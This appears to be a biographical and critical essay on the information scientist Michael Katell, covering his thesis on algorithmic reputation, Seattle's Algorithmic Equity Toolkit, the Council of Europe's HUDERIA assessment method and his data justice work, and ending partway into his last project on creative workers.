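# Michael Katell: from the University of Washington to the Alan Turing Institute

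## Katell's career and his thesis on algorithmic reputation

Michael Katell (1965–2024), known as Mike, was an American information scientist and AI ethicist. He studied how companies and governments use software to judge people, such as when deciding whom to hire, lend to or release on bail. He tried to work out what makes such judgments unjust and to help people contest them, in work that ranged from political philosophy to printed guides for city residents. He wrote most of his publications with others. His 2020 doctoral thesis, *Reflections on Algorithmic Reputation*, which he wrote alone, is the longest statement of his views.

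Katell studied music, moved to Seattle in 1989 and played in bands there, according to University of Washington Magazine's *Mike Katell, musician, community builder and AI ethicist, dies at 58*. He later became IT director at Columbia Legal Services, a nonprofit law firm that works on racial and economic justice, where his interest in the social effects of computing deepened. He spent ten years in IT at the firm, according to Tech Policy Lab's *TPL alumnus Katell passes away in London* (2024). He earned master's degrees from the University of Washington Information School in 2013 and 2017 and his doctorate there in 2020. As a doctoral student he joined the university's Tech Policy Lab, where he helped interview specialists in law and computer science about why technology policy fails. During those years he also worked with the researchers Meg Young and P. M. Krafft, and with the ACLU of Washington,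 on public oversight of surveillance in Seattle. He then moved to London for an ethics fellowship at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. He was a visiting senior lecturer at Queen Mary University of London when he died in London on 1 August 2024.

Some of Katell's early papers led towards the thesis. Tech Policy Lab lists two that were accepted in 2015: "Do Privacy and Privilege Converge?", for a privacy conference in Amsterdam, and "The Personal Information Exchequer Rights and Restitution Engine", for a workshop on value sensitive design. Value sensitive design is a method for tracing whose values a technology serves and whose it harms, and he used it again in the thesis. He also cites "Adverse Detection", a 2018 book chapter on police body cameras, in a thesis footnote on false entries in credit reports.

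### Profiling and automated decisions

Algorithmic profiling uses personal data to predict what people will do, or how valuable or risky they are. It grew out of targeted advertising. Marketers used to guess people's tastes from postcodes, warranty cards and membership lists, and they now have far more data from phones, payment cards and websites. Katell gives everyday examples. Buying a plane ticket helps advertisers sort thrifty travellers from extravagant ones. Being rude to a call-centre worker may lengthen the caller's next wait. Having a social media connection to someone the police are watching may bring police attention too.

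Profiles matter most when somebody acts on them. An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people or helps officials make them. In bail hearings, American courts have tried out tools that estimate the risk a defendant poses. One company sold landlords personality reports based on applicants' online profiles, and another, Lenddo, rated borrowers by their social media.

### Why call it reputation?

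Katell wrote the thesis under Adam Moore, an information ethicist, with a committee of Ryan Calo, Batya Friedman and Anna Lauren Hoffmann. Its main idea is that profiling is a form of reputation, which Katell calls algorithmic reputation. Vendors tend to present a profile as a measurement, which people mostly judge by its accuracy. Katell wanted to bring back the other questions people ask about a reputation: who formed it, by what standards and for whose benefit.

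Katell treats reputation as a process in which one person, the assessor, judges another, the subject. Some writers treat it as an object, a shared perception of a person, while the sociologist Erving Goffman's work suggests a performance, in which people manage the impressions they give. Katell prefers his account because the other two obscure the assessor. He divides the assessor's work into collection, synthesis and production.

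Katell's example is a supervisor at an office party. She notices some of an employee's behaviour and misses the rest, perhaps because she has also been drinking (collection). She decides whether what she saw was witty or boorish (synthesis). Then she tells someone about it, fitting the story to the listener (production). Software goes through the same stages. It gathers data as a by-product of ordinary life, compares each person with a model of similar people, and delivers an assessment to a paying customer. Cheap storage removes the limits of human memory, but designers still choose which data count and what a good outcome looks like. In Katell's view, software differs in its speed, its scale and an appearance of objectivity that hides those choices.

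People have some influence over their algorithmic reputations, but only if they know that someone is assessing them, understand the standard and have the means to meet it. A single parent who has just lost a job may know that unpaid bills hurt a credit record and still be unable to pay them.

The thesis concerns what Katell calls institutional reputation: judgments by governments, or by firms acting in similar ways, that people cannot escape and that seriously affect their lives. He did not want to regulate gossip. Credit scoring is his clearest example. Americans enter the system when they open a utility account or take a student loan, whether or not they want to, and a poor rating can keep them from getting a credit card, a flat or a job. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 lets them see and dispute their credit reports but gives them no direct way to challenge the three-digit score,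 which comes from a secret formula. He adds that the scores reward steady paid work and do not count unpaid care for children and old people, most of which women do.

### What Katell takes from Rawls, and what he changes

Katell used the work of the American philosopher John Rawls to explain when such judgments are unjust. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents, wealth or beliefs. He argued that they would choose rules that protect the badly off, since any of them might turn out to be badly off. Rawls is famous for the conclusions he drew from this about the distribution of wealth. Katell thought readers overemphasized those conclusions, and he drew more on Rawls's later book *Political Liberalism*, which is about how a society whose members disagree deeply can legitimately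 exercise power over them.

He starts from primary goods, Rawls's term for what any rational person wants whatever else they want: liberties, opportunities, income and the basis for self-respect. Katell argues that a minimum of reputation belongs on the list because self-respect depends on it. People find it hard to believe their own plans are worth pursuing if nobody else treats them as worth anything. So everyone is owed some standing as a human being before anyone assesses their conduct, and an assessor who marks people down for their race or disability withholds that minimum. Katell bases his demand for respect for persons on this argument.

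Above the minimum, people do earn good and bad reputations, largely under rules set by what Rawls called the basic structure, meaning the institutions that shape everyone's prospects, such as the constitution, the courts and the economic system. Katell accepts that judging people by such rules can be fair, but only if the rules are just and people have recourse, meaning a chance to understand a decision and contest it. He bases his demand for accountability on recourse, an idea he takes from Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano, who point out that someone refused a loan also loses whatever the loan would have paid for.

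Katell bases his demand for transparency on public reason. Rawls held that when citizens use state power on fundamental matters, they owe one another reasons that people of different faiths and philosophies could all accept. He limited this requirement to constitutional questions and some matters of basic justice. Jonathan Quong has argued for extending it, where possible, to every political decision in which citizens coerce one another. Katell goes further and applies it to private power that is coercive and that people cannot escape. He also counts powerful firms as part of the basic structure, since they now distribute many of the goods that Rawls expected public institutions to distribute. Such a firm owes the people it judges reasons they can examine and dispute, and it cannot give those reasons while keeping its method secret. Katell accepts that not every standard can be fully open,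 and his demand covers decisions on which a decent life depends.

Most of the argument depends on this extension to private firms, and a critic would attack that step. Rawls asked more of the state because hardly anyone can leave it. Katell notes that a car rental company can refuse a customer its own cars, while a court can stop that person from legally driving any car. He argues that employers are more like the court than the rental company because they become an institution when they act alike, so an applicant rejected by one gets the same treatment from the next.

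### A video interview, step by step

Readers can check that answer against his long case study of HireVue, a Utah company that sold a system for interviewing job applicants by video and scoring them. Katell examined the system as it stood in 2020, using press reports, the company's publications and six of its patents.

Candidates answered recorded prompts alone on a phone or computer. The company claimed that a half-hour interview could yield up to 500,000 data points. Its patents describe software that estimates heart rate from magnified video, counts filler words, records mistakes in filling out forms and notes how cluttered the room is. Katell assumed that the product broadly matched the patents, but it is uncertain whether it did everything they describe. The system then compared each candidate with a model of employees the employer considered successful. Facial movements accounted for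 29 per cent of the score, and words and tone of voice for the rest. The employer received the score and decided whether to show it to the candidate.

Katell proposes judging a hiring procedure's fairness by whether candidates would find it at least minimally acceptable if they could decide on everyone's behalf from a fair starting point, as Rawls's imagined founders do. He doubts they would, for reasons that match his three demands. On respect, he cites research showing that face and speech recognition make more errors with women and people of colour. A model built on past hires can also repeat past exclusion. Amazon scrapped a recruiting tool that had learned from a decade of mostly male hires and rejected qualified women. On accountability, candidates could not learn what had counted against them, and career counsellors told CNN that they did not know what to advise. On transparency, HireVue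 described its methods as scientifically validated but tested them in-house and published no details, and Katell remarks that employers also trusted the polygraph for decades.

HireVue's best defence was that human interviewers are biased and just as opaque; one company representative called people the "ultimate black box". Katell concedes that the software might do better than human interviewers. But he argues, following Hoffmann, that removing prejudiced managers treats discrimination as the fault of bad individuals and does not address the unequal schooling, housing and hiring that shaped the data.

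Katell had no access to HireVue's code or data, and he left interviews and other fieldwork to later research, so he could not show that the company had misjudged anyone. He did show that an outsider had no way to find out, which is enough to support the complaint about transparency but not one about discrimination. The claim that people cannot escape is also weaker here than for credit. He cites an estimate that 98 per cent of Fortune 500 companies used some kind of automated hiring system, so applicants to large firms could hardly avoid the technology. But HireVue built some of its models for particular employers, and a low score at one firm need not have followed a candidate to the next, the way a bad credit record does.

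### The objection from ideal theory

The philosopher Charles Mills criticized Rawls in a way that bears directly on this project. Mills argued that because Rawls designed an ideal society with no history of slavery, conquest or colonial rule, his theory offers no guidance on correcting the injustices that such a history leaves behind. This objection applies even more strongly to algorithmic profiling, because the data come from the real history. Arrest records, for example, reflect whom the police chose to arrest, and hiring records reflect whom managers chose to hire.

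Katell takes the criticism seriously and does not claim to refute it. He answers that ideals are a useful standard for measuring existing institutions, that democracies already argue about reform this way, and that Rawls's later work on legitimacy suits imperfect societies better than the original thought experiment does. Later in the thesis he makes a stronger reply, though he does not present it as one. He argues that when a society's rules are unjust, the reputations people earn under them lose moral weight. For example, if a dominant retailer pays less than a living wage and has driven out other employers, it is no longer clear that anyone can fairly call its workers "deadbeats" for claiming public assistance.

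A Rawlsian therefore has grounds to distrust a score that comes out of an unjust history. But as Mills pointed out, this does not tell anyone how to repair that history. Katell's explanation of discrimination in hiring reflects this gap, since it relies on Hoffmann and hardly on Rawls.

Rawls reserved full membership of his society for people capable of reasoning and cooperating in certain ways, and Martha Nussbaum objected that this excludes many disabled people from the start. Katell sympathises but also sets this objection aside, accepting for the sake of his argument what he calls a potentially flawed account of personhood. The omission is awkward because the thesis's main example is software that scores faces and voices, which people whose disabilities affect their expression or speech have particular reason to fear.

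## Seattle's surveillance law and the toolkit made with the ACLU of Washington

In Seattle, Katell worked with Meg Young and P. M. (Peaks) Krafft to help residents question the technology their city used. Young was another doctoral student at the University of Washington Information School, and Krafft was a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute. The three formed the Critical Platform Studies Group. A Tech Policy Press profile of Young describes it as a nonprofit that works with civil rights groups on algorithmic accountability. They wrote about Seattle's surveillance law, the definition of AI and, in 2022, corporate influence on research. They also led the development of the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, a set of printed and online aids that help people identify government algorithms and ask about them.

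### How the ordinance works

Seattle passed its first surveillance ordinance in 2013, after residents objected to security cameras on the waterfront and a police wireless network. According to Government Technology, nobody reviewed the police's 2016 purchase of Geofeedia, a program for monitoring social media, because the law covered only hardware. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Washington campaigned for a stronger law, and the city adopted a new ordinance in 2017.

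In *An Action-Oriented AI Policy Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates* (2021), Krafft, Young and colleagues explain how the newer law works. The city publishes a master list of the surveillance technologies it uses, and city staff write a surveillance impact report on each one. A working group of community representatives adds its view of the effects on race and social justice, and residents can comment, including at public events. The City Council then considers the report and decides whether to approve the technology.

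Residents can therefore question officials before the council votes, but only if they know what to ask.

### What city staff overlooked

The ordinance covers surveillance, and its drafters did not have algorithms in mind. In *Municipal Surveillance Regulation and Algorithmic Accountability*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2019) examined whether such a law could help control algorithms. They used Seattle as their main case, surveyed similar efforts in five other cities, and compared how the laws described technologies, involved the public and set acceptable uses. The University of Washington's data science centre, the eScience Institute, describes the Seattle part as ethnographic research, meaning close study of how the staff worked and thought.

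The staff who carried out the ordinance thought about the technologies in terms of the data they collected and the risk to privacy. They did not regard the systems as algorithmic, even though several relied on machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples. Automated license plate readers use machine learning to recognize letters and numbers, and booking photo comparison software uses facial recognition to match a picture against police mugshots.

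The accounts differ on how often staff failed to recognize a technology as algorithmic. The study's abstract refers to "notable cases", while *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (Katell, Dailey and colleagues, 2019) says that staff did not consider any of the listed technologies algorithmic. Even the milder account describes a problem for oversight. An official who thinks of a license plate reader as a camera will report how long the city keeps the pictures, but may never consider how often the software misreads a plate or who suffers when it does.

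Young and colleagues recommended that laws distinguish more finely between types of system, and that cities add risk assessment tools to the review process.

### Is a plate reader AI?

In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, a paper Katell co-wrote, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019) showed 98 AI researchers six technologies and asked whether each was based on AI. Unlike city staff, who saw a plate reader as just a camera, 80 per cent of the researchers agreed at least somewhat that plate readers were based on AI. The figure was 74 per cent for booking photo software, 93 per cent for Apple's assistant Siri, 60 per cent for the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, 11 per cent for an infrared camera and zero for binoculars.

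The paper also compared how researchers and policy documents define AI. Some definitions compare machines with people, for example by calling AI the imitation of human intelligence. Others describe how well a system reasons or achieves a goal. In a second survey, 65 per cent of 86 researchers preferred a definition based on reasoning or goals. The team then read 40 policy documents on AI from 2017 to 2019. Of the definitions they found, 57 per cent compared AI with humans. Fifteen of the documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

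The authors worried that lawmakers who picture AI as humanlike will regulate machines that do not exist yet and overlook those their police already use. They recommended the definition used by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, which covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" towards goals set by people. The researchers surveyed were also mostly concerned about the present. 83 per cent agreed that oppression and discrimination were relevant issues for AI and 82 per cent agreed that economic inequality was, compared with 42 per cent for threats to humanity's existence.

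The survey provides good evidence on the narrow question about plate readers, and a second sample recruited through personal networks gave similar results. The evidence for the argument about lawmaking is weaker. The researchers did not interview lawmakers, and the documents came from companies and advocacy groups as well as governments. They showed that two groups of people define AI differently, but did not trace any gap in a law to a definition of AI as humanlike. The Seattle study comes closer to tracing such a gap, though for only one city.

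### From officials to activists

Katell led the toolkit project, according to the UW eScience Institute's *Developing an Algorithmic Equity Toolkit with Government, Advocates, and Community Partners*. Young ran community engagement, Krafft was faculty adviser and Bernease Herman led the data science. Four student fellows joined them for the summer of 2019.

In January 2019 the team proposed to help officials with a tool for spotting algorithmic systems and a checklist of red flags, which would have filled the gap it had found among city staff. The ACLU of Washington became a formal partner in February. The team had planned to consult community panels near the end, but the partners asked to be involved throughout. In June the ACLU persuaded the team to write mainly for community organisers and activists. The project had become participatory design, in which designers make a tool together with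 the people meant to use it.

Two other organizations joined. Densho, which preserves the history of the incarceration of Japanese Americans during the Second World War, wanted a way to explain algorithmic bias to people without technical training. CAIR-WA, the Washington branch of the Council on American-Islamic Relations, defends the civil rights of Muslims and was concerned about police use of surveillance to track them. According to the UW eScience Institute, these meetings turned the team's attention to surveillance systems in particular.

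The team also adapted its tools to the new audience. Activists who knew little about government technology could not be expected to evaluate a system using the checklist, so the team rewrote it as questions for officials to answer.

The data scientists who reviewed drafts of the toolkit wanted full descriptions that correctly named concepts such as clustering and classification, two ways software sorts data. Organisers found this language overwhelming. The team mostly sided with the organisers and replaced explanations of machine learning with questions about how people use a system, such as whether its operator knows how accurate it is. The team also kept revising the definitions with the data scientists to keep the plain language accurate.

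In August 2019 the team held three panels, one each of racial and social justice activists, immigrants' rights activists, and advocates for formerly incarcerated people. It paid the panellists and asked them what was most and least useful in the drafts. The panellists wanted something shorter and clearer that people could use on the spot, with more about harm. The team did not have time to meet every group in the ACLU's coalition, and it acknowledged that the groups it chose had more influence on the result.

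### The four tools

The ACLU of Washington (2020) released the toolkit on 26 May 2020. It has a flowchart, a system map, a worksheet and a questionnaire.

The flowchart uses yes-or-no questions to help people work out whether a technology is an automated decision system. Its answers are deliberately tentative. The technology is "probably" such a system, could be a surveillance tool but is probably not an automated decision system, or is probably neither. The team wanted people to keep asking about borderline cases, including ordinary software such as Microsoft Excel when an agency uses it to make decisions about people. They also avoided questions used in other flowcharts about whether a machine can "see", because comparing machines to humans encourages people to think that only humanlike machines count as AI.

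The system map defines the terms and shows how surveillance tools, databases and decision systems connect with agencies, companies and residents. Residents fill in the blanks on the worksheet with what the vendor, the agency and other sources say a technology is for, and how somebody could misuse it. The team added the worksheet because a flowchart forces every system into a few categories.

Users can put the questionnaire to officials and vendors, for instance during a public comment period. It covers technical failure modes, which are ways the system can go wrong, such as matching a face to the wrong person. It also covers social failure modes, the injustices a system can cause while working exactly as intended. The partners wanted hard questions that officials could answer, and rejected ones designed only to stump them. The team did not tell users to support a ban or any other policy,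 although the ACLU of Washington advises in its introduction to the questionnaire that some systems may be risky enough by design to reject outright.

### Trying the questions on a plate reader

A plate reader photographs passing cars, converts the plates to text and compares them with "hot lists" of vehicles the police are looking for. Seattle police reported having 19 vehicles with this equipment in 2018, according to the Jackson School of International Studies at the University of Washington.

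A resident using the flowchart would first consider whether the technology responds to input data. It does, since it takes in photographs. It also makes guesses and suggestions: the software guesses which characters are on the plate, and a match suggests that officers stop the car. It identifies vehicles in the data and uses other recorded data, the hot lists. The resident would conclude that the technology is probably an automated decision system, which Seattle's staff had missed.

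The next questions, on technical failure, are whether anyone other than the manufacturer has tested the plate reader's accuracy, how well it works on Seattle's streets, and how officers learn to catch its errors. Katell and colleagues note that some readers do not detect which state issued a plate, so a driver from Arizona could be mistaken for one from Pennsylvania with a similar number. The ACLU of Washington (2022) recounts that in 2009 San Francisco police handcuffed Denise Green at gunpoint because a plate reader had misidentified her car as stolen. A good answer to the last question would be a rule that officers must read the plate themselves before stopping anyone.

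Even if a plate reader never made a mistake, a resident would still want to know who is on the hot lists. If the lists include people with unpaid parking tickets, police will stop poor drivers more often, and in many American cities that means more Black drivers. The resident should also find out whether the police will reuse the scans for other purposes. Records of where a car has been can reveal where its owner lives and worships. New York police used plate readers to watch Muslims for more than a decade, and more accurate readers would have made that surveillance more effective.

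### The pilot

In June 2020 the team tried out the toolkit with members of the ACLU's coalition who were new to it, in an hour-long session during one of the coalition's regular Zoom meetings. After a brief introduction to each tool, participants applied the toolkit, thinking aloud, to one of three technologies: risk scores for defendants awaiting trial, Clearview AI's facial recognition app, or a local university's app for tracing COVID contacts.

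Krafft and colleagues report in their paper on the toolkit that people with varied technical backgrounds could use the materials. Most found the questionnaire very useful. Some were surprised by how many technologies counted as automated decision systems under the flowchart. Two said the toolkit would inform the state campaigns they were working on.

The pilot is reasonable evidence that experienced advocates can follow the materials when the designers are there to help. But the designers had picked and introduced the examples, and the paper gives no attendance figure or comparison with people who didn't use the toolkit. The pilot cannot show whether a resident working alone would classify an unfamiliar system correctly. It also ended before the most important step, when a resident puts the questions to an official, so it cannot show whether asking them changes anything. The summer team had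 earlier used a better design, surveying advocates before and after they read a draft, but its account of the method gives no scores.

### The lessons, and the cost of staying local

Some months before the toolkit came out, Katell et al. (2020) drew three lessons from the project in *Toward situated interventions for algorithmic equity*. They argued for situated interventions, meaning remedies for algorithmic harm that are built with the people affected and suited to one place and its politics. They cited the feminist theorist Donna Haraway, who argued in "Situated Knowledges" that people always know things from a particular position.

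Many useful remedies, such as training officers to check a match or giving residents a say before the council votes, require no change to the software.

Describing harm as bias also suggests that more accurate data would fix it, and can draw attention away from whether to use a technology at all. The team ran into this problem in its own work. The students had built an online demonstration of facial recognition's errors, and they worried that viewers would conclude the software only needed improving, so they added statements from community members about the dangers of facial recognition that works perfectly. The toolkit released in 2020 did not include the demonstration.

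The warning is good and fits Katell's argument, in his thesis, that removing prejudice from hiring does not change unequal schooling and housing. But the team was worried about what viewers might think, and did not show that talk of bias had misled anyone. Errors also matter in themselves, as they did to Denise Green, and are often the easiest fault to prove to a council. The questionnaire sensibly keeps both kinds of question.

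The remaining lesson is the most open to dispute. Katell et al. found that community organizations got more from materials made for their own setting than from "scalable" ones meant to work anywhere. But making local materials takes time, people and money. The toolkit took about a year and had 17 key contributors, by the count in ACLU of Washington's *Our Team*, and the team could not find money to translate it from English. It also has gaps because it was made in Seattle. The team cut back questions about privacy and data security because Seattle already had policies on them, so activists in a city without such policies would have to add their own. The toolkit also relies on officials holding a public comment period, which may never happen in a city with no surveillance ordinance.

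Katell and his colleagues argue that much of the benefit came from the process. Civil rights lawyers, technologists and people who had lived under surveillance had to explain themselves to one another, and the resulting shared understanding may have been the project's most important product. Other groups can't get that understanding by downloading the toolkit. But most of the toolkit's questions would make sense in any city, Katell and his colleagues hoped to carry the approach elsewhere, and the ACLU of Washington (2020) invited other groups to change and reuse the materials. It probably makes sense to share the questions widely and repeat the meetings in each place, which would take less work than starting again.

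The national ACLU has since taken a more scalable approach with its *Get the Flock Out Toolkit*, a guide for campaigns against license plate readers. People in any American city can use it to learn how to search council agendas for contracts and whom to contact. But it covers only one technology and starts from opposition to it, whereas the Seattle team left residents to reach their own view.

### After the toolkit

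There is little evidence of how residents later used the toolkit, but the ACLU of Washington kept its broad idea of an automated decision system. In a 2022 article for the public, the organization applied the term to license plate readers, facial recognition and gunfire detectors.

The ACLU had wanted a state law to go with the toolkit. It drafted a bill on automated decision systems in 2019, but the bill failed, and supporters were still trying to pass a law in 2023, according to The Nexus of Privacy's *Another try at regulating Automated Decision Systems in Washington state* (2023). Their later bill, SB 5116, would have banned discrimination by algorithm and made agencies disclose the systems they use. The revised version, Washington State Legislature's *SSB 5116*, defines an automated decision system to include any algorithm that supports a government decision to treat one resident differently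 from another. That definition would make it harder for officials to argue that a license plate reader is only a camera.

A separate proposal, HB 1951, reached a House committee in January 2024. In *Washingtonians Deserve Better Than HB 1951*, Scherer (2024) testified for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, that the bill was among the weakest of its kind in the country, partly because it did not require anyone to notify workers and consumers or give them an explanation. WaTech (2024), Washington's technology agency, does offer state agencies guidance on buying automated decision systems.

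Seattle's ordinance has stayed in use, with mixed results for the people it was supposed to give a voice. Oron (2023) reported in *Seattle Has Ignored Concerns Over SPD Use of Surveillance Technologies* that the council unanimously approved six police surveillance technologies in February 2023, and that residents complained the council had ignored their concerns. Better questions can improve a public hearing, but the council still makes the decision under the ordinance.

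The city's reviews still depend on whether a technology counts as surveillance. The City of Seattle's *Q2 2025 Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2025) lists 57 technologies and projects that its Privacy Office reviewed in three months. The office judged two to be surveillance technology; one was exempt, and the other fell under an existing impact report. The remaining 55 could include an algorithm that makes decisions about residents but does not meet the city's definition of surveillance, and the ordinance would not require an impact report on it.

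## Policy research at the Alan Turing Institute, 2020–2024

Katell worked at the Alan Turing Institute as an ethics fellow and later a senior ethics fellow. He wrote mostly for officials there, whereas his work in Seattle had helped residents question officials. The institute set up its Public Policy Programme in May 2018 to help governments use data and AI to improve public services, on the principle that governments would benefit only if they put ethics and safety first. Judging by Katell's publications there, an ethics fellow's job was to turn general principles into procedures that an agency or company could follow.

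Katell did this research in teams, usually with David Leslie, who is listed first on most of the work. Katell is fourth of six authors on a proposal for assessing AI systems, second of twelve on a review of data justice, and first of fifteen on a report about creative workers. None of the three includes a breakdown of who wrote which part. His role is on record only for the report about creative workers, a project he led until he died.

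### A human rights test for AI systems

The Council of Europe is an organization of 46 states, separate from the European Union, that oversees the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2019 it set up a committee to explore a treaty on AI. Katell and five colleagues wrote an introduction to the subject for the Council, *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021). It explained how AI systems work and set out options for a legal framework.

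The committee's policy group also asked the institute to design a way of assessing how a particular AI system might affect people's rights. In September 2021, the team submitted *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework for AI* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), which proposed a four-stage process. Suppose, for example, that a city where 60,000 people claim housing benefit wants software that picks out claims for fraud investigation.

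The process begins with a risk analysis. The project team writes a summary of what the software is for, where its data comes from and whom it could affect, and then answers about 70 questions. Some answers should halt the project, for instance if the city cannot show that the software has a legal basis. Other answers point to problems the team must work on. Many claimants are poor or disabled, so the team would answer yes to a question about vulnerable groups. That counts as a major risk factor, and the team would have to pay particular attention to discrimination in the later stages.

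The team then scores each possible harm by adding three numbers:

*risk index = gravity + people affected + likelihood*

Gravity runs from 1 for a minor harm to 4 for a catastrophic one, and the team has to assume the worst case. The number of people affected adds from 0.5 for 10,000 or fewer to 2 for more than a million. Likelihood adds from 1 (unlikely) to 4 (very likely). In the proposal's worked example, discrimination has a gravity of 3, and the 60,000 claimants add 1. If the team thinks discrimination is likely, that adds 3, for a total of 7, which is in the "high" band of 6.5 to 7.5. The city should then consult experts and claimants on whether the risk is tolerable, and involve claimants throughout the project.

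Risk analysts more often multiply severity by likelihood, but Leslie and colleagues add the numbers because they treat the categories as roughly logarithmic, with each step up a scale representing a multiplication of the real quantity. Their weights also ensure that a grave harm still counts when it affects a small group. Going from 10,000 claimants to more than a million adds 1.5 points, while going from "possible" to "very likely" adds 2.

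But the result depends heavily on judgment. If the team decides that discrimination is merely possible, the total drops to 6, the risk becomes "moderate", and a narrower response may be acceptable. The team making that decision also wants to build the software. The authors told the committee that the scoring was unexplored territory, asked it to look closely at the method, and used the number only to decide how much work the later stages needed.

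The team then engages with the people affected. It works out which claimants have most to lose and least influence, and considers what its own members might overlook because of their backgrounds. The guidance includes holding meetings when people can attend, offering transport, explaining the right to privacy before discussing how the software might infringe it, and making sure people can get independent legal and technical advice. Katell's team in Seattle had also worked with community groups, but those groups helped design the tool itself.

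In the third stage, the impact assessment, the team and the claimants review the harms again and look for any the team missed. They consider how serious each harm is, how many people it would reach and whether anyone could undo it. In line with United Nations guidance, they now treat likelihood as secondary, so the city cannot ignore a grave harm because it seems improbable. A late payment might be easy to put right, but a family evicted after the city wrongly stopped its benefit could suffer for years, especially if it had no savings.

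The team and the claimants then write a plan together. They should first try to avoid each harm, then reduce it, then restore people to their earlier position, and offer compensation only where the other options are impossible or ineffective. The city might avoid some evictions by never stopping a payment based on the software's output alone. It would also have to name the people responsible for each measure and give claimants a way to complain.

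The last stage is an assurance case, a structured argument that the system meets goals such as safety and fairness. A city that called its software fair would have to explain how it had made it fair and provide evidence, such as error rates for disabled claimants and for others. The team would repeat parts of the process whenever the software, the law or the population changed.

Claimants would get much of the transparency and accountability that Katell had demanded in his thesis. Human rights lawyers had long asked for them too, so he may not have been the one who added them. The process is also very demanding. The proposal runs to more than 300 pages and apologizes for its length. A small agency could fill in every form without changing its plans.

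### What the Council of Europe adopted

The Council of Europe's new Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted a much shorter version, HUDERIA, on 28 November 2024, almost four months after Katell's death. The Council's ministers approved it in February 2025 and resources for the risk analysis a year later. The Council's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) traces the method to the Turing proposal but requires less of its users.

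The new version no longer has a scoring formula, and the city in the example could rate risks by any method. A mitigation plan has replaced the assurance case as the fourth element, so the city would no longer have to make a formal argument that its software was fair. It could also reorder the stages, leave some out, or decide that it did not need to consult claimants. One strength of the new version is a set of "zero questions" near the start, about whether AI suits the problem and whether existing methods would work better.

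HUDERIA is guidance with no legal force. Once in effect, the Council's treaty on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, binds the states that ratify it, but they can meet its requirements on risk without using HUDERIA. The European Union ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026.

The fullest account of HUDERIA in use is Leslie and Klymchuk's *From Treaty to Practice*, which describes a 2024–25 pilot in which Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation paired companies with mentors who had legal expertise. Their products included a video analytics platform, a fitness app and a tool for filling in doctors' reports. Participants asked for basic training in human rights, more examples of how severe a harm might be for different groups, and help complying with the EU's AI Act at the same time. In August 2025 the ministry added HUDERIA to the services of its AI sandbox, where companies test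 products with official guidance.

Leslie helped create the method and Sofia Klymchuk advises a Ukrainian deputy minister, so neither is neutral. They call the pilot a success but describe no product that a company changed or abandoned because of it. The participants' requests suggest that companies could follow the steps with a mentor's help but struggled to judge severity, which is the hardest part of the method and the one the formula was meant to simplify.

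The Council has put much of its effort into training. It opened a HUDERIA Academy in June 2025 with participants from four continents, and in 2026 it advertised a version for 20 local and regional authorities, according to fundsforNGOs, a website that lists grants. The method is still unfinished. The Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026) records that in April a committee was working on guidance about engagement, responsibilities and public procurement, and had put off work on templates. Several organizations that applied to observe the committee said they used HUDERIA or drew on it. Few public accounts describe a government agency taking one of its own systems through the whole process, and such accounts would be needed to show that the method works.

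### Data justice

Data justice is the study of how collecting and using data distributes power, benefit and harm. The Montreal centre of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments formed in 2020, commissioned the institute to produce guidance on the subject. Leslie, Katell and colleagues reviewed the literature in *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (2022), and the project also produced guides for policymakers, developers and affected communities.

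The review builds on the work of Linnet Taylor, who in 2017 defined data justice as "fairness in the way people are made visible, represented and treated" because of the data they produce. The three pillars of Taylor's framework are visibility, engagement with technology and non-discrimination. Leslie and colleagues thought the framework was valuable but too focused on technology and markets. They replaced its pillars with six of their own: power, equity, access, identity, participation and knowledge. They offered these as prompts for people examining a particular use of data, not as a definition, because they believed what data justice requires depends on the place and its history.

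The housing benefit software shows the difference. Someone using Taylor's pillars would check whether the data represented claimants fairly, whether they could opt out, and whether the software discriminated against any of them. Someone using the six pillars would also ask why the city was looking for fraud among tenants rather than, for example, landlords, and whether claimants had any part in that choice.

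Katell and his co-authors also wanted to widen the field's view of who studies injustice, where and when. Most early research came from universities in Europe and North America, and they drew on other traditions, including the southern African philosophy of Ubuntu, in which people become persons through their relations with others. They traced harmful data collection back to well before computers, to the records American slaveholders kept to get more work out of enslaved people and to the racial statistics behind eugenics. They counted activists' declarations as sources alongside academic papers.

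Twelve partner organizations, including AfroLeadership, Internet Bolivia, the Digital Rights Foundation and Open Data China, did their own research and evaluated the draft guides. The team's online survey was the weakest part of the project. It drew 28 responses from 13 countries, including the partners' own, and 21 respondents held advanced degrees, so it hardly reached the marginalized communities the team most wanted to hear from.

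The survey also gives little support for replacing Taylor's definition. Sixteen respondents agreed that the definition captured what they meant by data justice, ten strongly agreed and two were undecided. Some pointed to gaps in their comments, such as the role of colonialism and the treatment of people as passive sources of data. Later in the survey, respondents described data justice with words such as "power", "sovereignty" and "agency", which had not been among the most common at the start. But by then the team had shown them examples of data justice activism, which may well have prompted those words. The better argument for the six pillars draws on history and the partners' work and does not depend on the survey.

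### Generative AI and creative workers

Katell's last project was CREAATIF (Crafting Responsive Assessments of AI and Tech-Impacted Futures), a year-long study of how generative AI was changing creative work in Britain. Queen Mary University of London, the Turing and the Institute for the Future of Work ran it with four unions: Equity, Bectu, the Musicians' Union and the Society of Authors.

The team held three workshops in April and May 2024 with 52 freelancers recruited through the unions. It then ran two online surveys, one from 13 June to 31 August with 151 responses and a shorter one in October with 132. Including the workshops, the project had 335 participants. Katell, who led the project while the research was being set up, died partway through the first survey.

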